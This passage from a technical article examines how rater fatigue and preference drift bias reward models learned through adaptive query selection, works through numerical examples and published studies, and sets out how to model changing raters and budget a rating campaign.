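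Averaging over many raters helps when they drift independently. Suppose each rater's criterion moves by 0.3, independently and with equal probability in either direction. With 100 such raters, the average is typically off by only 0.03. But their combined answers still produce a flattened curve and too low a β, because adding raters doesn't reduce how much each one's criterion varies. If all 100 instead read the same news story and shift by 0.3 in the same direction, the average also shifts by 0.3, and adding more raters who have read the story doesn't reduce that error.

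## Why adaptive selection can make the error worse

In the calculations so far, the queries came in random order, so each kind of pair received an even mix of the rater's early and late answers. Adaptive selection removes the protection of that mix, and if the designer's model of the rater is wrong, it may also seldom choose the questions that would reveal the mistake.

### A straight line fitted to part of a curve

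*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using an example in which the true curve is y = x², but the analyst assumes a straight line through the origin, y = wx. Suppose x runs from 0 to 10 and every value matters equally. With plenty of data from the whole range, the best-fitting line has a slope of 7.5. This line is wrong nearly everywhere, but its average squared error of 125 is the lowest any such line can have.

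A designer who maximises expected information gain takes every measurement at x = 10 instead of spreading them out, because under her model a measurement at x carries information about w in proportion to x². The curve's value there is 100, so she estimates a slope of 10. At x = 5 she predicts 50, while the true value is 25 and the other line gives 37.5. Her average squared error is 333, and further measurements at x = 10 only make her more confident in the wrong slope.

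If she had assumed the right shape, y = wx², she would still have measured only at x = 10, but she would have found that w is 1 and predicted y correctly everywhere. The lopsided data increase the error only because her model is wrong. This extra error is called active learning bias. Sloman and colleagues measure it as the proportion by which the error after adaptive selection exceeds the lowest error the model could achieve. Here that is 333/125 − 1, or about 167%.

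A reward model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose each of the first three citations in a response adds 1 to a rater's score, and further citations add nothing. If the model values every citation equally, and the designer mostly asks raters to compare responses that have ten citations with responses that have none, the model will learn that a citation is worth 0.3, far less than the 1 that the first citation adds.

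### Regressions and gambles

Sloman and colleagues first simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 measurements each, in which the true curve was always quadratic. They fitted a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic. The quadratic and the cubic can reproduce the true curve, and with them adaptive selection reduced the error faster than random selection, although the two selection methods ended at the same level of error. With the straight line, adaptive selection ended with a larger error than random selection. The bias was larger when the true curve departed more from a line.

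In this kind of regression, the best next measurement doesn't depend on earlier results, so the designer could have planned all 100 in advance. A team that chooses one D-optimal batch before collecting any answers can therefore have the same problem.

Sloman and colleagues then set the model's assumed noise to a standard deviation of 1,000, when the true value was 100. The bias almost vanished, even when they kept the measurements chosen under the old assumption, so the improvement came from how the model interpreted the data. Some of the improvement probably reflects the scoring, which was based on the probability each model gave to new data. This score penalizes errors less when the model assumes more noise. An error of 100 lowers the log probability by 0.5 if the assumed standard deviation is 100, but by only 0.005 if it is 1,000. The fitted line may be nearly as far off as before, although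 the model is less confident in it.

Their other main test is closer to a rating campaign. Simulated people chose whether to accept a gamble, with a probability p of winning G and otherwise losing L, or to take nothing. The designer could ask about 200 such gambles, and her model assumed expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is

V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α

The simulated people instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better. They gave losses extra weight, Λ, and distorted the probabilities:

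V = w(p)G^α − Λw(1 − p)L^α, where w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

In both theories a person accepts with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βV)).

For an even chance of winning or losing $10, the gain and loss cancel under expected utility whatever α is, so V is 0 and the model predicts that people accept half the time. Someone who follows prospect theory, with α and γ at 0.5, Λ at 1.5 and β at 1, accepts only 33% of the time. Repeated answers to this gamble would show that the model is wrong. But because the model predicts 50% for every α, the gamble's expected information gain is zero. Adaptive selection therefore passes it over, whereas random selection would sometimes include it.

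When the simulated people followed expected utility, adaptive selection learned faster than random selection, and both ended at the same error. When they followed prospect theory, adaptive selection predicted their choices worse than random selection did. Setting β to 0.1 when its true value was 1, which assumes noisier choices, again reduced the harm. In a smaller test, Sloman and colleagues fitted a linear logistic model to yes-or-no answers generated by a nonlinear one. Adaptive selection improved when the model assumed more noise, but it still did worse than random selection.

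The paper acknowledges that this remedy slows learning, because a model that expects more noise learns less from each answer. Every test also fixed β in advance, so the results do not show what happens when a designer has to estimate it.

### Errors that add up or cancel

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break the error down further. For each query, let f* be the true value, f̄ the prediction of the best possible setting of the model, and f̂ the prediction of the model as fitted. The average squared error is the average of

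(f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first term is the error from misspecification, and no choice of queries can change it. The second is the error from fitting the model to limited or lopsided data. In the example with the curve, these terms are 125 and 208, and the third is zero, as it always is for linear regression. With other models, the third term can increase or reduce the total error. Suppose the true value is 0.6 and the best setting of the model predicts 0.7. If the fitted model predicts 0.8, the two errors add, which Tang and colleagues call amplification, but if it predicts 0.6, they cancel.

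Their criterion, R-IDeA, scores each candidate query in three steps:

1. Compute its expected information gain.
2. Multiply by 1 − λ times a ratio. The ratio compares how far the mix of queries would be from the mix that matters after adding this one with how far it is now.
3. Multiply by a factor between 0 and 1 that is higher when the fitted model disagrees with a second model. The second model stands in for the unknown f̄, and its training rewards it for fitting the answers while disagreeing with the first.

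The table works through two invented candidates, with λ at 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.5 needed for a factor of one half.

| Candidate | Gain (bits) | Ratio in step 2 | Score after step 2 | Disagreement | Score after step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual pair | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.146 |
| Typical pair | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.105 |

Information gain favours the unusual pair, the second step narrowly reverses that, and the third reverses it again.

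Tang and colleagues simulated three problems: fitting a line to a curve, locating two sources of sound, and predicting drug levels from blood samples. When the model was wrong and the settings were well chosen, R-IDeA had lower prediction error in all three than random selection, information gain alone, and the version that stops after step 2. In the last two problems, it also chose the least representative queries of the four methods, so representative sampling cannot fully explain its lower error.

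With other settings, the method did worse than random selection, in the sound problem when λ was 1 and in the drug problem when λ was 0.25. Tang and colleagues have no automatic way to choose the settings, and a team running a rating campaign would have to choose them without knowing the truth.

The argument for step 3 is also weaker than the results. Tang and colleagues want to ask questions where the two errors add up, because those answers should correct the most, but their criterion measures only the size of the disagreement. If the true value is 0 and f̄ is 1, fitted values of 11 and −9 are equally far from f̄, so the criterion scores them the same, even though the errors add up in the first case and partly cancel in the second.

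### From a wrong curve to a changing rater

None of these studies simulated fatigue or drift. The simulated gamblers had preferences that the model could not represent, but those preferences did not change between question 1 and question 100. Applying the results to a rater who changes is therefore an inference.

The inference is reasonable because a model with constant scores and a constant β is also misspecified for such a rater. But the mistake now depends on when she answers, rather than on what the designer asked, as it did in the gambles. If the queries come in random order, the mistake affects all kinds of query about equally. With adaptive selection, late queries differ from early ones, so the model can attribute a change in the rater to a difference between the pairs.

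The closest direct evidence comes from *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which simulates people whose preferences change once, after 10, 20 or 30 of 50 comparisons. Part of the motivation was a kidney allocation study in which many participants weighted patients' features differently from one daily session to the next.

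In the most drastic case, every weight switched to a new random value. With five features, the Bayesian method of Houlsby and colleagues overtook random selection within about 20 comparisons of the switch. With ten features, it did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse. Keswani and colleagues explain that the method still chooses new queries using answers the person gave before changing.

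Keswani and colleagues also compared two kinds of inconsistency. When people had stable weights but made random errors, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even at high noise. When the weights varied from one comparison to the next, the advantage disappeared at almost every level of variation. A rater with a low but steady β may therefore be a smaller problem for adaptive selection than one whose weights fluctuate. They did not simulate a β that falls over time.

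### When the close pairs come last

Designers have a reason to leave close pairs until late, because a few answers can settle the large differences and the remaining uncertainty is then about smaller ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that a designer needs decisions near a person's point of indifference to identify the preferences exactly, even though people probably find these the hardest. Not every rule leads to close pairs, and the information gain questions of Bıyık and colleagues were easier than the alternative. But a rule like Zhao and Jun's, which drops pairs once they are settled, will tend to leave the close ones for when the rater is tired.

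Suppose a rater starts with β = 1, and the two scores in each of her early queries differ by 2. Fatigue then cuts β to 0.5, and the scores in her late queries differ by 1. The analyst fixes β at 1 throughout.

1. On the early pairs, β times the gap is 2, so she picks the better response 88% of the time. The analyst correctly infers a gap of 2.
2. On the late pairs, β times the gap is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she picks the better response 62% of the time.
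3. With β fixed at 1, a rate of 62% implies a gap of 0.5. The analyst underestimates the late gap by half.

Now suppose the same queries come in random order, so that she answers half of each kind while fresh and half while tired. On the pairs with a gap of 2, she picks the better response 88% of the time when fresh and 73% when tired, an average of 81%. On the pairs with a gap of 1, the figures are 73% and 62%, an average of 68%.

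| | True gap | Estimated gap, close pairs last | Estimated gap, random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide pairs | 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| Close pairs | 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Ratio of the two | 2 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

When the questions are asked in random order, the estimates of both gaps are still more than a quarter too small, much as a drifting criterion flattens the curve. But they shrink by nearly the same proportion, so their ratio is almost right.

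A wrong ratio can reverse a ranking. Suppose the wide pairs differ by one step in accuracy and the close pairs by one step in tone. Response A is one step more accurate than response B, and B is three steps better in tone. The rater's scores favour B by 3 to 2. The reward model scores A higher, by 2.0 to 1.5, when the close pairs come last, but scores B higher, by 2.2 to 1.4, when the order is random.

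The analyst would see nothing wrong in the adaptive data, because a constant β of 1 with gaps of 2 and 0.5 fits the answers perfectly, and so does a falling β with gaps of 2 and 1. Estimating a single constant β wouldn't help either, because the ratio of the gaps would still be 4. The fatigue is visible when the questions are asked in random order. With 100 early and 100 late answers to wide pairs, the fall from 88% to 73% is about 2.7 times its standard error.

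The analyst will also be too confident about the late answers, which carry only a quarter of the information she assumes. A fixed β that was right for a fresh rater becomes an overestimate as the rater tires. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because the model gives mistakes too much weight. If a rater picks the worse response from a pair with a gap of 1, the probability of that answer under the true scores is 0.27 when the model assumes β = 1 and 0.05 when it assumes β = 3.

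A wrong β also affects the choice of queries. In one simulation, where a program could ask for several kinds of feedback, Ghosal and colleagues found that the right β mattered especially for choosing what to ask. The designer can treat β as another unknown, but then she has to use some queries to estimate it. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) shows that if a designer neglects such unknowns because they don't directly interest her, her estimates of the ones she cares about can be worse.

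### Reasons for less concern

Active learning bias doesn't always occur, even when the model is wrong. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, adaptive and random selection often performed about the same when the model was badly wrong. Bak and Pillow's adaptive method still tended to do better at the low lapse rates typical of people. If a rater's β falls from 1 to 0.9, the late gap in the example is 0.9, which few teams would notice.

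Adaptive selection may also do less harm to more flexible models. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) tested a correction that gives less weight to answers that the selection rule was likely to request. Suppose a designer will pick 100 queries from a pool of 1,000. Under random selection, each query has a 0.1% chance of being picked first. If the first query picked had a 1% chance instead, its answer gets a weight of about 0.19. If it had a 0.05% chance, its answer gets a weight of about 1.9.

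The correction improved linear regression but slightly worsened neural networks that classified images. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a large network tends to fit its training data too closely, and that training on unusually hard examples offsets this. By the same reasoning, adaptive selection may harm a reward model that learns only a last layer on fixed features more than one that the team retrains in full.

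The correction can remove the bias fully only if every query in the pool has some chance of being selected. A designer who normally picks the query with the highest gain can meet this condition by occasionally picking one at random. Sloman and colleagues likewise recommend adding exploratory trials.

Researchers are also developing update rules that tolerate a wrong model. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the standard Bayesian update for both choosing and interpreting experiments. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calls such replacements ad hoc and instead looks for designs that hold up in the worst case.

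These remedies are less convincing when the rater changes. A very flexible reward model will still fit the wrong gap of 0.5. The weights of Farquhar and colleagues correct for which queries the designer asked, but they cannot be used to infer how the rater would have answered the close pairs when fresh.

The best argument for adaptive selection is that fewer questions mean less fatigue. Suppose adaptive selection needs 200 answers instead of the 400 that random selection needs, and the rater's β on the late queries is therefore 0.75 instead of 0.5. The analyst then estimates the late gap at 0.75. The ratio of the two gaps is 2.7, still worse than with random order, but the reward model again ranks B higher, by 2.25 to 2.0. The estimated gaps of 2.00 and 0.75 are also closer to the true gaps than the 1.42 and 0.74 from the longer random campaign.

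This works only if adaptive selection halves the number of questions for live raters, which nobody seems to have tested for text. It also assumes that adaptive queries are no more tiring than random ones. If each one is twice as tiring, β falls to 0.5 after 200 answers and the benefit disappears. The team also has to stop at 200 questions, though it may be tempted to use the questions it saved on another 200 close pairs.

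## Models that let the rater change

An analyst who suspects that a rater is changing can include the change in the model. Each way of doing this varies a parameter that the plain Bradley-Terry model holds constant, such as the criterion c or the choice sensitivity β. The analyst then needs extra answers to estimate how that parameter varies.

### Trends, windows and random walks

The simplest way is to make time a covariate, which means one more input to the formula. If the criterion moves in a straight line, then

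P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B − c₀ − c₁t)))

where t runs from 0 at the start of the campaign to 1 at the end. For the rater who slowly tired of citations, c₀ is −0.5 and c₁ is 1. An analyst who estimates both will also get β right, because the model no longer has to treat the drift as inconsistency. With this rater's β of 4, 100 answers on pairs near 50–50 give c₁ a standard error of about 0.17. With a β of 1 the standard error is about 0.7, and it takes nearly 800 answers to bring it down to 0.25. A straight line also fails when the change reverses, as it did for person B in the study by Doll and colleagues.

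With a moving window, the analyst refits the model to only the latest answers, without assuming a particular shape for how the rater changes over time.

| Answers in the window | Lag behind the current criterion | Standard error | Typical total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The best window here is 200 answers, but the analyst has to know how fast the criterion moves to work that out. Two hundred answers are enough to estimate one criterion but far too few for a reward model with 4,096 weights.

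A random walk keeps all the answers and lets old ones lose their value gradually. The criterion at answer n is

cₙ = cₙ₋₁ + eₙ

where eₙ is a random step with mean zero and variance q. Statisticians call this a state-space model, since the answers are noisy evidence about a hidden state that keeps moving. Before each answer, the analyst adds q to the variance of her estimate, and the answer then reduces it. With β at 1 and q at 0.0001, the criterion typically moves by 0.32 over 1,000 answers. The standard error settles at about 0.14 and stays there, however long the campaign lasts. An analyst would know as much about a fixed criterion after 200 answers.

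Under this model, a designer should return to topics that a fixed-rater model would treat as settled. If she asks nothing about a topic for 1,000 answers, her standard error for the rater's criterion on that topic grows to at least 0.32, even if she once knew the criterion exactly, so the expected information gain of a question about it rises again. The model works poorly if q is badly chosen. If q is too large, the estimate shifts with every stray answer, and if it is too small, the model behaves as though the rater were constant. The model also adapts slowly to sudden changes. If the rater's criterion jumps after she reads a news story, the estimate in this example takes about 140 answers to move halfway to the new value.

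The analyst can let β vary over time in the same way, usually by modeling its logarithm so that β stays positive. This takes more data because pairs near 50–50 give almost no information about β. With known scores, 100 answers on the best pairs still leave a standard error of about 15%. If β falls by 30% between two such batches, the drop is only 1.7 times its standard error.

### Attentive and inattentive spells

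Inattention often comes in spells. A switching model gives the rater two hidden states, attentive and inattentive, and a probability of switching out of each state after every answer. For example, an attentive rater might have a 1% chance of becoming inattentive after each answer, and an inattentive one a 9% chance of recovering, so that she is inattentive for a tenth of her answers on average. She might pick the better response of an easy pair 95% of the time when attentive and pick at random otherwise.

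Suppose a model in which raters switch between attentive and inattentive states gives a rater a 0.10 probability of being inattentive. If she gets an easy pair wrong, that probability rises to 0.53, and if she gets the next easy pair wrong too, it rises to 0.90. A model with a constant lapse rate of 10% would give a probability of 0.53 that each error was a lapse, because it treats lapses as independent. The switching model also lets the analyst discount the answers around the errors, including those that look sensible.

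Fitting the model requires easy pairs, since attentive and inattentive raters answer a 50–50 pair alike. It also requires a long record, because with these numbers 1,000 answers contain only about nine inattentive spells from which to estimate how often they start and end. The model fails worst when an attentive rater disagrees about which pairs are easy, because it will mark her sincere answers as inattentive and give them little weight.

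### Quick Change Detection

When people learn a task, their improvement often follows a known shape, and an experimenter who assumes that shape has only a few numbers to estimate. Zhao, Lesmes and Lu (2019), in *Efficient assessment of the time course of perceptual sensitivity change*, introduced a method of this kind called quick Change Detection (qCD). They first used it to follow how the eye adapts to darkness. The version for learning assumes that the threshold on trial n is

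T(n) = a + k·exp(−n/τ)

where a is the final threshold, k is how far the threshold falls and τ sets how quickly it falls. The experimenter starts with a prior over all three numbers. Before each trial she chooses the stimulus with the highest expected information gain about the three together, so each answer teaches her about the whole curve, past and future. After the session she can also use all the answers to re-estimate the threshold on every trial.

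*Assessing the detailed time course of perceptual sensitivity change in perceptual learning* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) compared qCD with a staircase and with random stimuli. Observers reported which of four directions a cloud of dots was moving in, and the threshold was the share of dots that had to move together. One simulated observer's threshold started at 0.66 and approached 0.275 with a time constant (τ) of 80 trials. The staircase gave one threshold estimate per 80 staircase trials. Because these alternated with qCD trials, each estimate covered 160 trials in all, and the observer's true threshold halved during the first 160.

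| Method | Average estimate of the starting threshold (true value 0.66) | Standard deviation | Typical error of the average curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| qCD, all answers used | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Staircase, blocks of 80 | 1.87 | 2.79 | 6% |
| Random stimuli | 0.67 | 0.75 | 21% |

The staircase estimate exceeds 1, which is impossible for a share. It came from extending a fitted curve back to a part of the session where the threshold was changing too fast for the blocks to track.

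It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from choosing better stimuli, because Zhang and colleagues analysed the random trials without the prior that qCD had. In a second simulation study, *Evaluating the performance of the staircase and quick Change Detection methods* (2019), they used qCD's model of change to analyse answers collected by staircases. The estimates improved a great deal, although the stimuli were the same. An analyst may therefore gain much of the benefit by re-analysing existing data.

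The second study also shows that qCD's estimates were less accurate during the session than afterwards. When qCD could use only the answers so far, its average threshold estimate was off by about 4%, compared with 1 to 3% for the best staircase, though qCD's estimates varied less from run to run. When it used the whole session, the error was about 1% or less. An adaptive designer has to choose each new question using the less accurate estimates made during the session.

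Zhang and colleagues also tested five people in up to 1,920 trials over three days. The thresholds from qCD and the staircase typically differed by about 22%, and their correlation was 0.88. They chose a task that people learn slowly so that the staircase could keep up. The human data therefore show that the methods agree when change is slow. The evidence that qCD does better when change is fast comes from simulation.

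For a rater, the natural use is a β that rises with practice:

β(n) = β_end − (β_end − β_start)·exp(−n/τ)

There is some support for letting β change while the criterion stays fixed. In one task in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, discrimination improved, while the data were about five times as probable under a fixed point of indifference as under one that moved. But a single exponential curve can only level off, so it cannot describe a rater who learns for a week and then tires. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues mention chaining several exponential curves or using a version without a fixed shape. They also warn that qCD works only if the person changes no faster than the method learns. They fixed the slope and lapse rate in advance in these studies, but the slope is the quantity most likely to change in a rating campaign.

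### Minimum entropy and repeated change

In *The multivariate adaptive design for efficient estimation of the time course*, Chen, Engel and Wang (2019) studied a mathematically equivalent rule that chooses the stimulus expected to leave the least entropy. Their example was the tilt aftereffect, in which diagonal stripes appear tilted away from the vertical after someone looks at vertical stripes for a while. The orientation that looks diagonal shifts over time as a − b·exp(−ct), where c is a rate, not a rater's criterion.

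They simulated 810 people with 200 trials each, and measured the area between the true and estimated curves, so smaller numbers are better.

| Rule for choosing the stimulus | 5 blocks of 40 trials | 10 blocks of 20 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum entropy | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| Predicted answer closest to 50–50 | 10.1 | 14.8 |
| Staircase | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Random | 26.8 | 28.6 |

The simple 50–50 rule did about as well as minimum entropy because Chen and colleagues had fixed the slope and lapse rate, leaving only the curve's position unknown. They had also drawn the simulated people from exactly the values in the prior, which favours any method that uses the prior.

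Longer blocks helped because the shift had time to finish. A block of 20 trials, one every three seconds, lasts a minute. Someone who shifts at a rate of 0.01 per second completes only 45% of the shift in that time, so the experimenter has to estimate the rest.

Adaptation starts afresh in each block, so the experimenter sees the same curve five or ten times, but a rater learns the guidelines only once. An analyst can compensate by pooling raters if she assumes that they learn at similar speeds.

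### Discounting old preferences

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, brought drift into direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO gives every recorded choice the same weight. Their version, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the contribution of a choice made at time t by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95 and 100 past time steps, the latest choices have a weight of 1, those made 13 steps earlier about a half, and the oldest less than 0.01. All the weights together add up to about 20 steps' worth of data.

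The method assumes an upper limit B on the total size of the drift, but no particular shape. For a model with d weights and T steps, the suggested γ is 1 − √(B/(dT)), which is 0.95 when d = 8, T = 100 and B = 2. Son and colleagues' bound on the reward lost when preferences drift shrinks with the fourth root of the number of answers, whereas comparable bounds for constant preferences shrink with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many answers instead of four times as many.

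All the drift in their experiments is constructed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three kinds of data:

- In the first, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, and ordinary DPO about 55%.
- In the second, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's. The advantage grew to as much as 20 percentage points when nearly all the labels differed and the switch came late. When 70% or fewer differed, the two methods did about equally well.
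- In the third, preferences moved from helpfulness towards safety. The advantage was over 10 points when the change was gradual.

These changes are far larger than any that have been measured in a rater. For the abrupt switches in the third dataset, Son and colleagues also used the date of the switch to set γ, and a real team would rarely know that date. Knowing it may matter less than it seems, because in a small synthetic test any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy. With no drift, the method matched ordinary DPO.

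Of the two simpler remedies also tested, a moving window eventually did about as well as discounting in the synthetic test but took more training steps. The other, adding the time step to the prompt, is the nearest equivalent to a covariate and made no meaningful difference.

Discounting older answers is right for a rater who has changed her mind, but it can do harm if she is tired. Suppose she is fresh for the first 50 steps and tired for the last 50. With γ at 0.95, the tired answers get 93% of the total weight. The method has no β that changes over time, so it treats her growing inconsistency as if she cared less about the differences between responses.

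### Reliability that varies between raters

Models of rater reliability estimate something like β, and some use it to choose which rater to ask. They allow for differences between raters but assume each rater stays the same over time.

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) draw a pair at random and then pick the rater whose answer is expected to leave the smallest error in the reward weights. They prove that with enough random queries the estimates converge on the truth, whatever mix of raters answers, as long as each β is positive, finite and known. The proof uses the correct β in every likelihood, so it does not cover a rater whose β has fallen without anyone noticing.

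In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), a program chooses at each step between acting on its current beliefs and paying a rater to compare two items. In one example, a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student can consult professors. Their β ranges from 0, for random answers, to 50, for answers that are almost always right. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate β from data, but they assume that each professor's β stays fixed and that all professors share one set of preferences. Their planning method can handle hidden quantities that change, so a designer could in principle add a β that falls with each question, though planning would become harder.

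*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) estimates each trainer's reliability as the answers arrive. The model gives each trainer a single consistency level and counts every answer equally towards it, so the estimate is slow to reflect a change. For example, if a trainer is right on 450 of the first 500 answers and 60 of the next 100, a simple running estimate is 85%, although the trainer's current rate is 60%. The simulated trainers in the paper's experiments never changed in this way.

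### Questions about fatigue and questions about reward

Once the model contains a number for fatigue, a designer who maximises total information gain may spend her questions on measuring it. Statisticians call such a number a nuisance parameter, because the analyst has to allow for it but has no interest in its value. If w stands for the reward weights, the gain for the reward alone is

gain(x) = H(y | x, D) − average over w of H(y | x, w, D)

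In the second term, the designer averages over the possible states of fatigue before she computes the entropy.

Suppose a rater is equally likely to be fresh (β = 3) or tired (β = 0.2), and equally likely to want sources or brevity. The query can be either a check pair or a taste pair. In the check pair, one response has an obvious error and scores 1 lower whatever her taste. In the taste pair, the better-sourced response scores 0.3 higher if she wants sources and 0.3 lower if she wants brevity.

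| Query | Total gain (bits) | Gain for the reward alone (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check pair | 0.175 | 0 |
| Taste pair | 0.067 | 0.037 |

Total gain favours the check pair, which cannot reveal anything about her taste. The gain for the reward alone favours the taste pair.

But this calculation leaves out the check pair's indirect value. The designer would learn an average of 0.37 bits about the rater's taste from a stronger taste pair, with a gap of 1, if she knew whether the rater was tired, but only 0.19 bits if she didn't. As with the swapped buttons, a greedy designer assigns no value to a question that only makes later answers easier to interpret.

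Ignoring fatigue can also lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose the rater wants sources and is tired, but the designer is 95% sure that she is fresh. On the stronger taste pair, the rater picks the briefer response 45% of the time, and when she does, the designer becomes 93% sure that she wants brevity. If the designer had known that she was tired, the same answer would have made the designer only 55% sure.

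*Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* calls this kind of harm negative interference. It shows that the resulting bias can be extremely large, and that reducing it depends on estimating the nuisance parameters accurately. The designer therefore has to divide a limited budget between questions she cares about and those that let her interpret the answers. For one special case, the paper suggests alternating between two measures of information gain, with a rule for when to switch, but it leaves such algorithms to later work.

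Its analysis assumes that the designer knows the correct formula for the answers and can say which parameters are the target and which are a nuisance. Both assumptions are hard to meet when a rater's fatigue and preferences might be changing at once.

### Tired, or of a different opinion?

At the start of a campaign, a rater has a β of 2, and a citation adds 1 to a response's score, so she picks the response with the extra citation 88% of the time. By the end, she picks it only 62% of the time. She may have tired, so that β has fallen to 0.5 and a citation is still worth 1. Or she may have changed her mind, so that β is still 2 and a citation is worth 0.25. The formula uses only the product of β and the difference in score, which is 0.5 in both cases, so more answers to the same kind of question cannot show which change occurred.

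Questions about something else can help. Suppose brevity also started out at 1.

| Pairs that differ in | Start | End, if she is tired | End, if she cares less about citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | 88% | 62% | 62% |
| Brevity | 88% | 62% | 88% |

Fatigue shrinks every difference by the same proportion, whereas a change of mind usually affects some features more than others. The designer can use this to tell them apart only if she keeps asking about brevity, and if she uses adaptive selection with a fixed-rater model, she may have stopped because she considered it settled. Even if she keeps asking, a rater who has come to care less about everything gives exactly the same answers as a tired one. To separate those two cases, she has to assume that something has stayed the same, such as the rater's opinion of certain anchor items.

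In the laboratory, Gao and colleagues separated a change in what people saw from a change in how they answered by using a different task, in which people rated how distorted the faces looked. For raters, response times are a possible second source of evidence. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for A or B builds up at random around an average speed v until it reaches a boundary at distance b on either side. If v is the difference in score, then in suitable units

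P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

and the average decision time is (b/v)(2P − 1). The first formula is Bradley-Terry with β equal to 2b. A rater who becomes hasty has a lower b, and one whose preference has weakened has a lower v. Suppose she first picks A 88% of the time and takes ten seconds on average. If either b or v halves, she picks A 73% of the time. But the hasty rater now takes about three seconds, and the one with the weaker preference about twelve.

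The paper assumes that all raters share one boundary, so an analyst would have to relax that assumption to detect haste. A tired rater who doesn't rush may still take in less of what she reads and build up evidence more slowly, which looks like a weaker preference. With long responses, reading time may also hide a difference of a few seconds.

### Which preferences to keep

Even a model that tracks a rater perfectly gives a different set of scores for each date, and the team has to decide which to use. Son and colleagues treat present preferences as the most important. They acknowledge that the trained model then stays fixed, so future users will get a system that reflects older preferences.

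A rater's latest preferences are a sensible choice when she has learned something relevant. Someone who has found out how often chatbots invent references has good reason to be stricter about them, and her early answers were mistakes by her own later standard. The latest preferences are a less sensible choice for the rater who grew tired of citations after reading several thousand responses. Most users have not read that many and may want what she wanted in her first week. If she is there to represent them, her early preferences are the better guide. If a doctor was hired for her medical knowledge, the model should probably use her current judgments.

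It is harder to decide whether to use a rater's early or latest preferences when the queries changed them. If a week of questions about citations taught her to look for them, a team that uses her latest preferences is partly training its reward model on the effects of its own choice of questions. In adaptive selection, a program chooses the questions because their answers are likely to be informative, which is not a reason to want her to care more about citations. But if the team uses her early preferences, it loses anything true she learned about citations.

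Fatigue needs different treatment from a change in preferences, because a team that wants a rater's current preferences has no reason to want her current β. The team can take the scores from the end of the campaign and use a separate β for each date, so that answers she gave while tired count for less. This works only to the extent that the model can distinguish fatigue from a change in preferences.

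## Running and auditing a rating campaign

A model that tracks a changing rater needs answers that reveal the change, and the team has to plan for those answers before the campaign starts. Suppose 20 raters answer 500 queries each, at ten dollars an answer. The team could divide the queries like this:

| Kind of query | Per rater | All raters | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen adaptively | 380 | 7,600 | $76,000 |
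| Chosen at random | 50 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Repeats of anchor items | 50 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Catch trials | 20 | 400 | $4,000 |

The random queries also train the reward model, so the real overhead is closer to the $14,000 for repeats and catch trials.

### Practice before the counted answers

Practice trials keep the fastest part of a rater's learning out of the data. Jones (2018) gave each participant 20 practice trials of increasing difficulty in *Sit still and pay attention*, a study of children and adults judging images. Twenty practice queries per rater would add $4,000 to the budget. Twenty may not be enough, since volunteers in the QUEST+ validation study kept improving at the harder tasks after 64 practice trials.

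Calibration means checking that raters understand the instructions in the same way. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters separately scored the same five conversations, then met to discuss their disagreements before scoring the main set. Such a meeting should settle what the instructions mean without telling raters what to prefer. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that guidelines and examples can pull later judgments towards them, so raters may agree more because they have adopted the team's preferences.

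A team also needs a pass mark for attention tests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) required ten training tasks and held back each work queue until its raters had passed at least 85% of the attention tests. Applying the mark to each rater is safer, because a queue with 17 perfect raters and three who fail every test also averages 85%.

### A random share throughout

The team first fits the reward model without the answers to the random queries, then uses those answers to test how well the model predicts answers to queries that the selection rule did not choose. Suppose the model predicts that the higher-scoring response will win 80% of the time, but raters pick it only 70% of the time. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points if the answers are independent, so the model is clearly overconfident. After the test, the team can add these answers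 to the training data.

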